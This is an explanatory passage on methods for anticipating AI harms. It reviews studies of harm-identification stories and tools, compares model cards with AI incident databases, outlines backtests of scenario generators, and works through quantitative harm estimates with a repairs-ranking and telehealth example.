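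| Comparison | Entropy difference | Published t-value (without sign) | Standard errors, if every harm is independent | Standard errors, if each person counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion and control | 1.37 | 686 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| Reading and control | 0.60 | 319 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Discussion and reading | 0.77 | 376 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

A difference of about two standard errors is the usual minimum for statistical significance, so the gap between the discussion and control groups is probably not due to chance. Reading stories alone, which takes fewer resources and is the method most teams would want to use, has a less certain effect.

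The cause of the difference is also unclear. Besides stories, the discussion group had more time, five extra slides on using stories to think about harms, and simulated experts who discussed the system's risks. No group had the discussion without the stories. If an expert mentioned economic loss and a participant then wrote it down, it would be counted in the table as a sign of broader thinking. A simulated expert who discusses what could go wrong comes very close to identifying harms, a task Zhao and colleagues say they leave to people.

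Sorting the answers into types adds more uncertainty, because the two people who did it agreed only moderately (0.44 for harms and 0.40 for benefits). This matters most for rare types. Four of the discussion group's 17 types come from a single mention each, so classifying one answer differently could remove a type.

The participants' comments don't help much either, because the quotations, as published, can't be matched to the conditions. The paper quotes P9, P10 and P11 as people who had seen stories, but its table of participants lists P1 to P15 as the control group. The numbering may have restarted in each group.

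Finally, the study measured the breadth of people's answers, not their correctness. If someone wrote that a carbohydrate estimator could cause political harm, the answer would raise the entropy whether or not it made sense. Zhao and colleagues reply that breadth suits early exploration because, before a system exists, focusing on a few familiar risks may hide others, and detailed remedies would be premature.

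This is a good defence for a brainstorm, but people doing an impact assessment need to know how many of the 68 harms would pass a plausibility check. If many of the unusual ones failed, the advantage over the control group could shrink considerably.

### Why 150 simulated respondents don't confirm it

As a robustness check, Zhao and colleagues repeated the study with 150 simulated people, 50 per group. A language model answered as each person, based on a short biography such as that of a 32-year-old Arab woman with a background in nursing. Further prompts had a model review each answer and add lessons to a "playbook" that the simulated person used in later answers. Harm entropy again rose, from 1.841 in the control group to 2.208 with stories and 3.159 with stories and discussion.

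The paper's "converging preliminary evidence" isn't independent confirmation, because a language model wrote all 150 answers and any habits it has can appear in all of them. The materials also suggested some of the answers. The simulated discussion group received a transcript in which experts debated risks such as privacy violations and cultural bias, and it then named cultural harms 34 times. The other two simulated groups never mentioned them, and the discussion group of real participants named them only twice.

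The simulation therefore mostly shows that a model given a more varied prompt writes more varied answers. It could still be useful before a real study, because researchers can remove a harm from the materials if simulated participants keep repeating it.

### Farsight and AHA!

*Farsight* provides better evidence on whether people can think of more harms once they no longer have help. As someone writes a prompt for a new AI application, the tool displays news about related incidents and generates an editable tree of uses, stakeholders and harms.

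The study involved 42 people at Google who build prototypes with language models. They first spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser could cause, without help. They then examined a toxicity classifier with one of three aids: the full tool, a simpler version without the editable tree, or a written guide. Finally, they listed harms that an article summariser could cause, again without help.

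People named 2.4 more harms on the last task than on the first after using the full tool, 3.0 more after using the simpler version, and 0.1 fewer after using the written guide. The guide included a taxonomy of 20 types of harm, which some participants described as a mental checklist. The difference in results is some evidence that a list of types doesn't replace concrete examples, although the guide may also have tired people out.

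Before using the tool, most participants began with ways the model could fail, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them began with who would use the summariser and for what. One participant first focused on protecting the AI company and later thought about the people using the product.

The evidence on quality is much weaker. Seven raters scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity, and neither average changed significantly. *Farsight* interprets this as consistent quality, but the raters agreed barely more than expected by chance (0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity). A real change could easily go undetected in scores this noisy. For example, three raters scored the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage journalists' reputations as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4.

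Participants also disagreed about far-fetched uses. For example, the tool suggested that scammers might use a maths tutor to explain complex investment schemes to victims. Some people found this relevant, while others thought it unrealistic and useless. One participant argued that even a wrong suggestion helped, because it raised the question of who else might use the tutor. Participants may have had different purposes in mind, such as brainstorming or choosing what to fix first.

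Some participants also felt anxious because they could do nothing about the harms they had seen, and one warned that people have a limited "empathy quota".

The output of AHA!, the 2023 tool that *Farsight* builds on, is closer to the stories. According to *RiskLens* (2026), which reviews such tools, AHA! takes a planned deployment and generates examples of how failures could harm particular stakeholders.

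| | AHA! | Farsight | Stories by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A planned deployment | A prompt that someone is writing | A scenario based on a model card |
| What people receive | Short examples of harm to particular stakeholders | News reports and an editable tree | One good and one bad story, with or without a discussion |
| Who took part in the evaluation | Responsible AI researchers, in interviews | 42 prototype builders | 45 people, mostly technical |
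| What the evaluation measured | Researchers' views of the tool | Harms named before and after, without help | Variety of harms named after the stories |

Interviews can show whether specialists find AHA!'s examples useful, but not whether readers then think of more harms. The other two studies measured that more directly, though neither followed people beyond a single session.

### Getting the attention of people who don't want to take part

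Most of these studies involve people who agreed to spend an hour thinking about harm. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a technology organisation where many data scientists had little interest in responsible AI (RAI). One skipped the fairness section of a template, and another team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

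They therefore generated "sticky" stories, designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours. Evaluators considered 99% of the sticky stories severe and 78% surprising, compared with 68% and 35% of stories from a simple prompt.

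In a study of 29 practitioners, those who read sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary stories, and named five times as many new categories of harm. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the choice of story matters a lot when readers are reluctant.

Stories that are memorable because they are severe or surprising are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. A housing association that reads only about carbon monoxide and trapped tenants may neglect the request about a broken window that waits an extra week every winter. Memorable stories are a good way to open a meeting, but they shouldn't determine which repairs are funded first.

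### A use alone, or a use with a failure

A story includes a failure, so its readers don't have to imagine one. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They wrote 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, many of them based on real incidents. Half of the conditions presented only a use, such as finding a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. The other half added a failure, such as a recipe containing a cereal with nuts. Each of the 960 participants, all in the United States, saw one scenario in one format, so about 20 people saw each version.

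People who saw only the use described what might go wrong and a possible consequence. Those who saw the failure described a consequence of it. Within a scenario, both groups tended to name similar risks. Those risks depended more on the use than on the type of failure. The recipe and a trivia quiz both involved a failure of common sense, but people associated the recipe with bodily injury and the quiz with wasted time and false beliefs.

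So people can often work out the consequences of familiar uses without being told about a failure. But those who saw only the use missed some causes. They mostly mentioned false or poor answers, and rarely malicious use or improper data collection. Describing a failure may therefore be most useful when users don't normally see its cause.

The study compared formats using only the themes people mentioned most often in each scenario, and 20 people per version is too few to detect small differences. About 93% of participants already used generative AI, and the scenarios mostly described everyday tasks. Tenants might find it harder to guess what a ranking system does with their messages. Li and colleagues acknowledge that most scenarios also cast the reader as the user, which may have discouraged people from thinking about misuse.

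Participants considered most of the failures and consequences likely, whereas people in an earlier study that didn't use such scenarios rated most risks as unlikely. Li and colleagues suspect that a concrete situation makes a risk easier to relate to. If so, reading a good story may be enough to make a group think a harm is more probable. The association should therefore estimate frequency from its records rather than by polling people who have just read the scenarios.

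### Running a session without fixing people on the examples

Govers and colleagues compared teams with and without AI help in ten workshops with 54 people. AI improved the teams' assessments of a chatbot companion, but not of a system for allocating donor kidneys, where specialist knowledge matters more. They recommend that AI offer only hints early in a session, and step in unasked only when a group gets stuck or runs out of ideas. Later, it can help organise and refine what people have said.

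This suggests the following sequence for a meeting of tenants and repairs staff. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but each step addresses a problem in the studies above.

1. **Describe only the use.** Explain that software ranks repair requests and that staff read them in that order. Everyone then writes down, privately, who might come to harm and how. Private lists also help people who dislike speaking first.
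2. **Give hints when ideas run out.** "What if the message has only six words?" leaves more to the imagination than the boiler story does.
3. **Read three or four short stories.** They should differ in who is affected and what goes wrong. At least one should end well, perhaps because a coordinator notices a badly ranked message. Tell people which details are invented.
4. **Trace each failure.** For every story, the group identifies the input, the output, the human decision and the consequence, and names someone who could have stepped in.
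5. **Write a second private list.** Ask for harms that involve a different person and a different failure from those in the stories.
6. **Choose something to do.** The group might have a member of staff read the bottom 20 requests every afternoon. A practical step may also reduce the helplessness that some people felt after using *Farsight*.

Far-fetched ideas can stay on the list until the end, with a note of who doubted them and why, because a tenant may know of a case that makes one seem ordinary.

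The two private lists also show whether the stories have narrowed people's thinking. Suppose all the stories are about messages that the model ranks too low. If 6 of 20 harms are of that kind before the reading and 16 of 20 are afterwards, the group has probably fixated on the examples, and this would be true even if its second list were longer.

A stronger test is to hold two meetings with different stories. One group might read about messages ranked too low, and the other about staff who stop checking the queue themselves. If each group mainly comes up with variations on the stories it read, the association should replace the stories with hints and run the session again with new people.

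## Comparing scenarios with incidents and real use

Generated scenarios are imagined, and so are the harms that people name after reading them. Records of AI failures and of how people use AI systems provide an outside check. Both kinds of record leave out a great deal, so they can reveal gaps in a scenario set but cannot show that it is complete.

### Developers, researchers and recorded incidents

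Rao and colleagues used incidents to find out whether model cards warn of the harms that make the news. They compared three collections:

- 37,401 mentions of risks in Hugging Face cards, as a sign of what developers worry about
- 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on 43 published frameworks, as a sign of what researchers worry about
- 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025, compiled from 4,406 media reports

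They compared the shares of the repository's seven categories in each collection:

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 40%, with system failures | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 40%, with discrimination | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
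| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

(The researchers' 40% covers the first two rows together, and is what the other five rows leave over.)

Developers' two main concerns account for about half of the incidents, so the model cards do cover relevant risks. The widest gap between the cards and the incidents is in malicious use. Most malicious-use incidents involve fraud and manipulation, such as deepfake videos that were used to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. One card for a text-to-video model warns that it "outputs realistic faces" but doesn't explain how criminals could use them.

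Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook harms that depend on how people behave, but the evidence is much stronger for developers. Malicious use makes up only five percentage points less of the researchers' risks than of the incidents, and part of that gap may come from labelling. People labelled the repository's risks, while GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it labelled 32 risks, about 3% of the list, as malicious use when people had put them in other categories. They argue that many of these weren't really errors because the categories overlap, but such differences could still change the percentages.

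The three collections also cover different systems. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, while the incidents include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. Some of the difference between cards and incidents may therefore reflect which systems have cards, rather than what developers fail to foresee.

### What a generator inherits from the card

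A generator that follows the cards closely will reproduce their gaps. If each scenario had a 4% chance of being about malicious use, matching its share of the developers' mentions, a set of ten would contain no such scenario 66% of the time. If the chance were 22%, matching its share of the incidents, that would happen 8% of the time.

The card for the repairs ranker doesn't cover misuse. A generator that keeps to the card will produce scenarios about short messages and tenants who don't write in English, but none in which a tenant discovers that adding "smell of gas" gets a dripping tap fixed the same day, and neighbours copy this until real gas leaks are hard to pick out.

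A generator with more freedom might well produce that story, but a reviewer would have to mark most of it as invented. Better prompting can't solve this, because the source doesn't contain the statement needed to support the story. The association has to find support elsewhere, perhaps in a record of people gaming a similar queue or in its own messages. It should also report card-based scenarios separately from the rest, or readers may assume that the developer disclosed risks it never mentioned.

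Another option is to change the generator. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) points to a possible bias in the range of impacts that leading language models generate, and suggests training smaller models on news coverage to get more variety. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) tried this with coverage from 266 news sites in 30 countries. A generator trained this way would probably write more about fraud, but it would also pick up journalists' preferences about which harms to cover.

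### What incident records can settle

A well-documented incident shows that a kind of failure is possible, and it can also expose a gap in a set of scenarios. If a hospital's triage software has failed in a way that the repairs ranker could too, and none of the association's 50 scenarios resembles that failure, the set is incomplete.

Incidents are much less useful for judging how common a harm is, because they reach a database through the media. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which studied the AI Incident Database, notes that the press prefers surprising or controversial events, and that only a very small fraction of the incidents it reports end up in the database, almost all from English-language sources. Other harms are deliberately hidden. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), people may conceal unauthorised use of AI at work or university,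 so it can be widespread but rarely reported.

Incident databases are especially likely to miss slow harms. They define an incident as a single event, and one of them, AIAAIC, requires it to be "sudden". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produces a reportable event. It also found no accounts from children, only from journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms. In housing, news outlets would report that a tenant was poisoned, but not that a thousand tenants each waited an extra week for a new window.

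Rao and colleagues use this argument to defend researchers, who devote 18% of their list to socioeconomic and environmental harm although it makes up only 4% of incidents. They call this focus forward-looking because systemic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. This is reasonable, but incident data can't confirm it, because the database would show a low count whether such harms were rare or merely unrecorded. Distinguishing the two would take other evidence, such as several years of repair times from before and after the ranker was introduced.

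The shares also depend on the database. Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems make up 1% of incidents in Rao and colleagues' sample but 9% in *RiskNet* (2026), a larger collection from news reports. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked only at deployed language-model applications and found misinformation to be the most common hazard. Definitions of an incident also differ. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

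Even a complete database wouldn't give a rate per use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a raw count combines: how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often a use leads to harm. Its example is conversations in which US users tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage them.

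| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the OECD's incident monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases after removing duplicates and general reports | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses as a share of those conversations | 60% | 33% |

The number of records rose almost tenfold, while the estimated number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds and the estimated rate of harm fell by almost half. These estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues apply OpenAI's published figures to every other chatbot. Under their model, the probability that use grew while the rate of harm fell is only 59%. But someone who saw only the records would have concluded that chatbots were becoming far more dangerous.

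Public attention can distort trends in reported AI incidents in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, warns that excitement about AI increases reports, while individual failures get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It says the second effect is probably much larger.

### Matching incidents to a use

Comparing scenarios with incidents requires first deciding which incidents are relevant. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026), a post on the AI Incident Database's blog, describes searching by model or vendor name as the least reliable way to find them.

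Searching for incidents by model name returns irrelevant ones and misses relevant ones. If the association sorted repair requests with a popular general-purpose model, a search for the model's name would return fake legal citations, romance scams and homework scandals. It would miss a relevant failure at a hospital that sorts patients' messages by urgency with another company's model. Kornilova and colleagues recommend matching by intended use, because many of these systems cause harm when someone uses them for a task they can't handle reliably, rather than through an inherent defect.

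The difficulty is that incident reports describe what went wrong and often barely mention what the system was for. An organisation's own records do describe the purpose, but surround it with details about data handling and approvals. The method in the post, developed by a company called Trustible, deals with this in three steps:

1. A language model reads each incident report and writes the statement of purpose that someone could have written before the system went into use.
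2. It reduces the organisation's description of its own system to a similar statement.
3. Software converts both statements into embeddings and ranks the incidents by similarity.

For the repairs ranker, the statement might be "sorts written requests for help by urgency, so that staff read the most urgent first". The hospital's statement would be almost the same, although the two original documents share few words. The method also suits organisations that want to keep most of their documentation confidential, since it needs only a short statement.

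The post reports no test of how often the matches are right. Trustible sponsors the database and employs Kornilova, so an independent test would be especially useful. Kornilova and colleagues warn that the language model may misstate a purpose, and that finding no match isn't evidence of safety.

*RiskLens* provides the nearest test, although it uses a different method. It matches products with past incidents by combining the similarity of their descriptions with eight features, including the type of technology, the field of application and the intended users. For 50 products, GPT-4o compared its suggestions with those of a system that used only description similarity, and chose *RiskLens* in 212 of 246 pairs (86%). For an email marketing tool, *RiskLens* suggested an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails, while the simpler system suggested one in which Amazon's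 Alexa proposed a dangerous challenge to a user.

The advantage held for later products. A version trained on products and incidents up to October 2024 won 85% of comparisons for 150 products from the following 20 months. However, GPT-4o judged these comparisons and had also written the relevance scores that *RiskLens* learned from, so its judgments may have been biased towards *RiskLens*. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This gives some support to GPT-4o's judgments, but a preference between two incidents doesn't show that either is relevant.

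The association could run its own test in an afternoon. A repairs coordinator would read 100 incident summaries and mark the relevant ones before seeing the software's ranking. The coordinator would then count how many of the marked summaries are missing from the software's top 20.

### What people do with AI systems

Incidents show only uses that went wrong. Data on ordinary use can show whether the uses in a scenario set occur in practice and which uses the set is missing. Herdel and colleagues compared GPT-4's ideas with research articles, but people use AI in many ways that no article covers.

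Researchers now have access to large collections of chatbot conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use was most common in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. In roughly a fifth of conversations, people were mainly expressing themselves rather than asking for information or delegating a task. A scenario set about office productivity would miss most of these uses.

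The study also shows that a fixed list of categories can hide uses. Many conversations fell under general headings in the study's standard list. When software grouped each country's conversations without a list, it found religious questions, self-reflection, translation, health and ways to earn money online. Scenarios checked only against the standard list could appear to have good coverage even if none involved someone asking a chatbot for religious guidance.

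Surveys can show which products people use. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. About 72% of these people had used ChatGPT, and only 15% had used a healthcare provider's product. Scenarios based on the cards of specialised health products, like the 38 product ideas that Zhao and colleagues used, would therefore miss the most common way of getting health advice from AI.

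The association needs data about its own system, because a study of ChatGPT can't show how tenants use a repairs form. It could compare observed and generated uses as follows:

1. Take a random sample of messages and remove names and addresses.
2. Summarise each message, and each scenario, in one sentence about what the person wants.
3. Group the messages before looking at the scenarios, so that the scenarios don't determine the categories.
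4. Sort the scenarios into the same groups, and note which uses the card mentions.

Language models can do much of the sorting. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), GPT-4o summarised each conversation in a sentence, and a smaller model assigned the summary to one of 15 topics. A single conversation can be hard to classify, so *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) had a model read all of a person's conversations first and write a short profile. This provides more context but exposes more private information, which would be hard to justify for a repairs form.

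Suppose the association sorts 1,000 messages and gets this result:

| What the tenant wants | Messages | On the card? | In the scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To report a new fault | 780 | Yes | Yes |
| To chase an earlier repair | 140 | No | Yes |
| To ask about rent | 50 | No | No |
| To complain about a neighbour | 25 | No | No |
| To say that someone is threatening them | 5 | No | No |

The scenarios cover 92% of the messages but only two of the five uses. The five messages about threats may matter most, since a model that ranks repairs could easily place them below a report of a blocked sink. They deserve new scenarios, which will be better supported by evidence than most because the association has seen this use happen.

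The association should also check the records for how staff use the ranking. If staff regularly close the bottom 50 requests unread, they are using the ranker to decide whether a repair goes ahead, which the card rules out. It is less informative when a generated use never appears in the sample, because the use may be unrealistic or just rare. If one message in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind.

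Usage data has gaps too, and misuse is a serious one. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. People got free access to chatbots in return for sharing their conversations, so someone planning a fraud would probably go elsewhere. The public non-toxic version also leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. Logs end with the conversation, so they rarely record whether anyone acted on an answer and came to harm.

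### How a backtest would work

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the past, then compares its forecasts with what happened next. For scenarios, it would show whether a set generated from a card anticipates later incidents better than simpler methods do. It would take six steps:

1. **Freeze the cards.** Choose a date and use each card exactly as it stood then. Researchers already have copies of Hugging Face from October 2022 and July 2024.
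2. **Generate the scenarios.** Use the same prompt and the same number of scenarios for every card, with no access to later documents.
3. **Seal the set**, so that nobody can improve a scenario after reading the news.
4. **Collect later incidents.** Include only those in which the harm began after the date. An incident that enters a database in 2025 may have begun in 2023.
5. **Match incidents to cards by intended use.** The people who do this shouldn't have seen the scenarios.
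6. **Score the matches.** Count an incident as anticipated if a scenario for that card has the same type of harm. Then apply a stricter test that also requires a similar AI subject and failure trajectory.

No published study appears to have compared scenarios generated from model cards with incidents and real use. Sidhu and colleagues say that AI incident analysis is at an early stage and that its open problems include forecasting, particularly of new kinds of failure.

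The closest precedent compares company filings with AI incidents. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that matter to investors, and their filings are public and dated. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 18,229 of these filings with 1,901 AI incidents. For each incident, it checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk, using the 24 types in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

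Companies had disclosed the right type beforehand for 45% of incidents. To find out how much of this was luck, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and counted again:

| Kind of incident | Disclosed beforehand | Expected after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security breaches | 62% | 54% |
| Harm to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 1% | 29% |

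The 62% looks much less impressive beside the 54%, because a company that lists many risks will match many incidents whether or not it understands its products. The 1% doesn't necessarily reflect poor foresight, since companies write filings for investors and harm to society may cost them nothing. Scenario generators aren't limited to risks that matter to investors, so they should do much better on this row.

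The study's result also depends heavily on the matching rule. With 24 risk types, half of the incidents were of a type that the company had not disclosed before the incident or in its next filing. With the seven broad categories, the figure fell to 42%, and if any disclosed AI harm counted as a match, it fell to 26%. Anyone running a backtest should therefore fix the rule before anyone sees the incidents, and have people check a sample of the matches, as Allmendinger and colleagues did. In 89 of the 94 cases, the company's passage described the harm that occurred.

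### When the generator already knows the answers

The training data of a language model trained in 2026 probably includes reports of incidents from 2025. When the model generates scenarios from a 2024 model card, it can reproduce those incidents from memory instead of predicting them from the card. Instructing it to ignore later events doesn't reliably prevent this.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest rates, scoring the models on a subset that simple guessing rules couldn't predict. GPT-5 chose the right answer for 76% of these (chance would give about 27%) but claimed to know only 38%. Among the facts it said it didn't know, it still got 61% right. Asking it to answer as of an earlier date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy. In a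 backtest, such a model would present remembered incidents as predictions. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) also found that such instructions have limits.

The developer's stated training cutoff is a better guide, but not an exact one. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, yet its accuracy on these facts fell to chance after mid-2021. That error is harmless in a backtest because it only shortens the period from which the model might recall incidents. Training data from after the stated cutoff would spoil the result, so testers need to check the cutoff. They could adapt the method by giving the generator one true and three false descriptions of each incident. The backtest can start from the date when the generator's accuracy falls to about 25%, which is chance.

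Contamination can also come from the card. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which examines forecasts of whether cancer trials will finish, warns that information supposedly from a trial's design may have been added to the record after the outcome. In the same way, a developer can add a limitation to a card after an incident. The first step of the backtest prevents this if testers use a saved copy of the card, not the current page, which may have changed while keeping its original date.

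The same paper shows how easily a careful design can fail. Its test on the newest trials could not rule out memorisation, though it seemed to, because every trial had reached its main completion date before Claude's training cutoff, and all but one before GPT-5.5's. The remedy was to add trials that ended after the cutoffs and to compare models with different cutoffs.

Both remedies would work for scenarios. GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023, and Qian and colleagues could still use it in their tests. A tester could give it the Hugging Face cards from July 2024 and score it on incidents that began later. But this would measure an old generator, and current ones may be much better. Adding a newer model would help separate skill from memory. If the newer model beats GPT-4o only on incidents from before its own cutoff, its advantage probably comes from memory.

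The cleanest method is to generate scenarios now, seal them and compare them with later incidents and real use. This rules out the possibility that the model is recalling events from its training data, but it takes years. Models trained only on text from before a fixed date would avoid the wait, but those that Qian and colleagues tested are small and did little better than chance even on facts from before their cutoffs, so they would probably write poor scenarios.

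### A fair baseline

A score is hard to interpret without a simple method to compare it with. In Rao and colleagues' data, discrimination, system failures and malicious use account for 73% of incidents. Someone who wrote one scenario of each of these three kinds for every model, without reading any cards, would therefore "anticipate" about 73% of similar incidents under the seven-category rule. Similarly, about three in four of the cancer trials run to completion, so always predicting completion is right about 75% of the time.

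A backtest of card-based scenarios needs at least four comparisons, each with the same number of scenarios per card:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The types of incident most common before the freeze date | Whether the generator beats a fixed list |
| Scenarios from another model's card, chosen at random | Whether the match between card and model matters |
| Scenarios from the model's name and task alone | Whether the rest of the card adds anything |
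| Scenarios by people who read the same card | Whether the generator does better than a human team |

Swapping cards is probably the most revealing test. Suppose scenarios from the right cards match 90 of 200 later incidents. If scenarios from swapped cards match 84, almost all of the apparent success comes from general knowledge about how AI fails. If they match only 40, the cards are clearly contributing.

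This comparison works only if the human team writes its scenarios before the incidents happen. People who read the news in 2025 can't forget it, so what they know about that year's incidents would contaminate their scenarios, just as training data from that year would contaminate a language model's.

A scenario that matches no incident shouldn't count as wrong, because the harm may have gone unreported or may not have happened yet. But ignoring unmatched scenarios would reward a generator for writing as many as possible. So every method gets the same number of scenarios, and the results should include how many of each method's scenarios a reviewer judged plausible before the incident reports came in.

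## Estimating how likely and how serious a harm is

A matching incident shows that the harm in a scenario can happen. An organisation deciding whether to use a system also needs to know how many people the harm might affect, and how badly. That information has to come from tests and records. A scenario helps mainly by specifying what to measure.

### What a generator's frequencies reflect

Suppose 40 of 100 scenarios about a mental health screening tool end with a missed suicide risk. That 40% depends on the prompt, which asked for harm, and on what the generator learned in training. Training alone can strongly affect what a generator writes. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that half of the 20,000 stories Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote in response to "write a story" included a lighthouse.

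A prompt that asks for harm makes harm look too common, but the resulting scenarios may still miss the strangest failures. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), text from language models tends to contain fewer rare or extreme outputs than human writing. No correction factor can fix these distortions, because neither is related to what happens in a clinic.

### Multiplying the links

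A failure trajectory split into input, output, human decision and consequence is already most of the way to an estimate. Each link needs a number:

expected harm = N × r × e × a × h

- N is the number of uses in a given period.
- r is the share of uses in which the risky situation arises.
- e is the system's error rate in that situation.
- a is the chance that a person acts on the error.
- h is the chance that harm follows.

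An invented telehealth service shows its therapists a risk score before each appointment, as the one in the MoodCapture scenario does. It holds 100,000 sessions a year, each with a different person, and 2% of these people are at acute risk of suicide. The model gives a low score to 30% of those at acute risk. Therapists who see a low score skip the suicide screening 10% of the time.

100,000 × 2% × 30% × 10% = 60

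So 60 people at acute risk leave without screening each year. If therapists skipped the screening in only 1% of these cases, the number would be 6. Both calculations use the same scenario and model and differ only in the therapists' behaviour.

Nobody knows how many of the 60 people who missed a screening come to harm as a result. Some will get help elsewhere, and some would have hidden their thoughts from the therapist anyway. The service can expect fewer than one case of harm a year if the rate is one in 100, but 12 if it is one in five. Until somebody has evidence, h should stay blank.

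The figures come from different places:

| Term | In the example | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses (N) | 100,000 | Deployment records, such as the booking system |
| Share in the risky situation (r) | 2% | Deployment records, from clinicians' own assessments |
| Error rate there (e) | 30% | A test of the model |
| Chance that someone acts on the error (a) | 10% | Observation of therapists |
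| Chance that harm follows (h) | Unknown | Health records from the following months |

Each rate has to apply to the people who remain after the line above. The model's average error rate can't be used for e, because the model may be much worse with people at acute risk than with everyone else. Similarly, a has to come from cases the model missed. Someone who seems well on camera may also seem well to a therapist, so therapists may skip screening more often with these people than with others.

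Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of multiplication for cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. There is little data on harm from AI, so they ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each term. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes how experts can use a model's benchmark scores to estimate the chance that a step succeeds.

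Ranges matter because uncertainty grows with every multiplication. If r is between 1% and 3%, e between 20% and 40%, and a between 1% and 10%, the number of unscreened people could be from 2 to 120. The total reaches those extremes only if all three terms are at their lowest or all three are at their highest. Murray and colleagues instead draw values at random from each range thousands of times, which shows how likely the totals in between are. They don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as job losses.

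### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Therapists skip screenings without AI as well. Suppose they do so for 4% of people at acute risk when they have no score, and for 1% when the score is high. The effect of the tool is then:

| People at acute risk | Unscreened without the tool | Unscreened with the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 whom the model misses | 24 | 60 | 36 more |
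| 1,400 whom the model flags | 56 | 14 | 42 fewer |
| All 2,000 | 80 | 74 | 6 fewer |

The failure scenario describes only the first row. Overall, the tool does slightly more good than harm, but it more than doubles the number of unscreened people among those it misses. If these are mostly people who mask their distress, they are harmed while others benefit, and the total would not show this.

A trial of AI-assisted lung pathology shows how much it can matter to subtract the errors people make without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings with AI, of which the AI got 120 wrong. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error. Without AI, the pathologist had also been wrong in 81 of those 93 cases and right in the other 12. Across all 5,264 readings, 32 diagnoses changed from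 right to wrong with AI, and 477 changed from wrong to right.

How harmful a system appears also depends on the baseline it is compared with. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems on real cases that general doctors had sent to specialists. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused it in 37%. Every system looks safer than doing nothing, but few doctors would do nothing, so ordinary practice is the fairer comparison.

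### What zero failures can show

A test that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 300 trials, the bound is about 1%.

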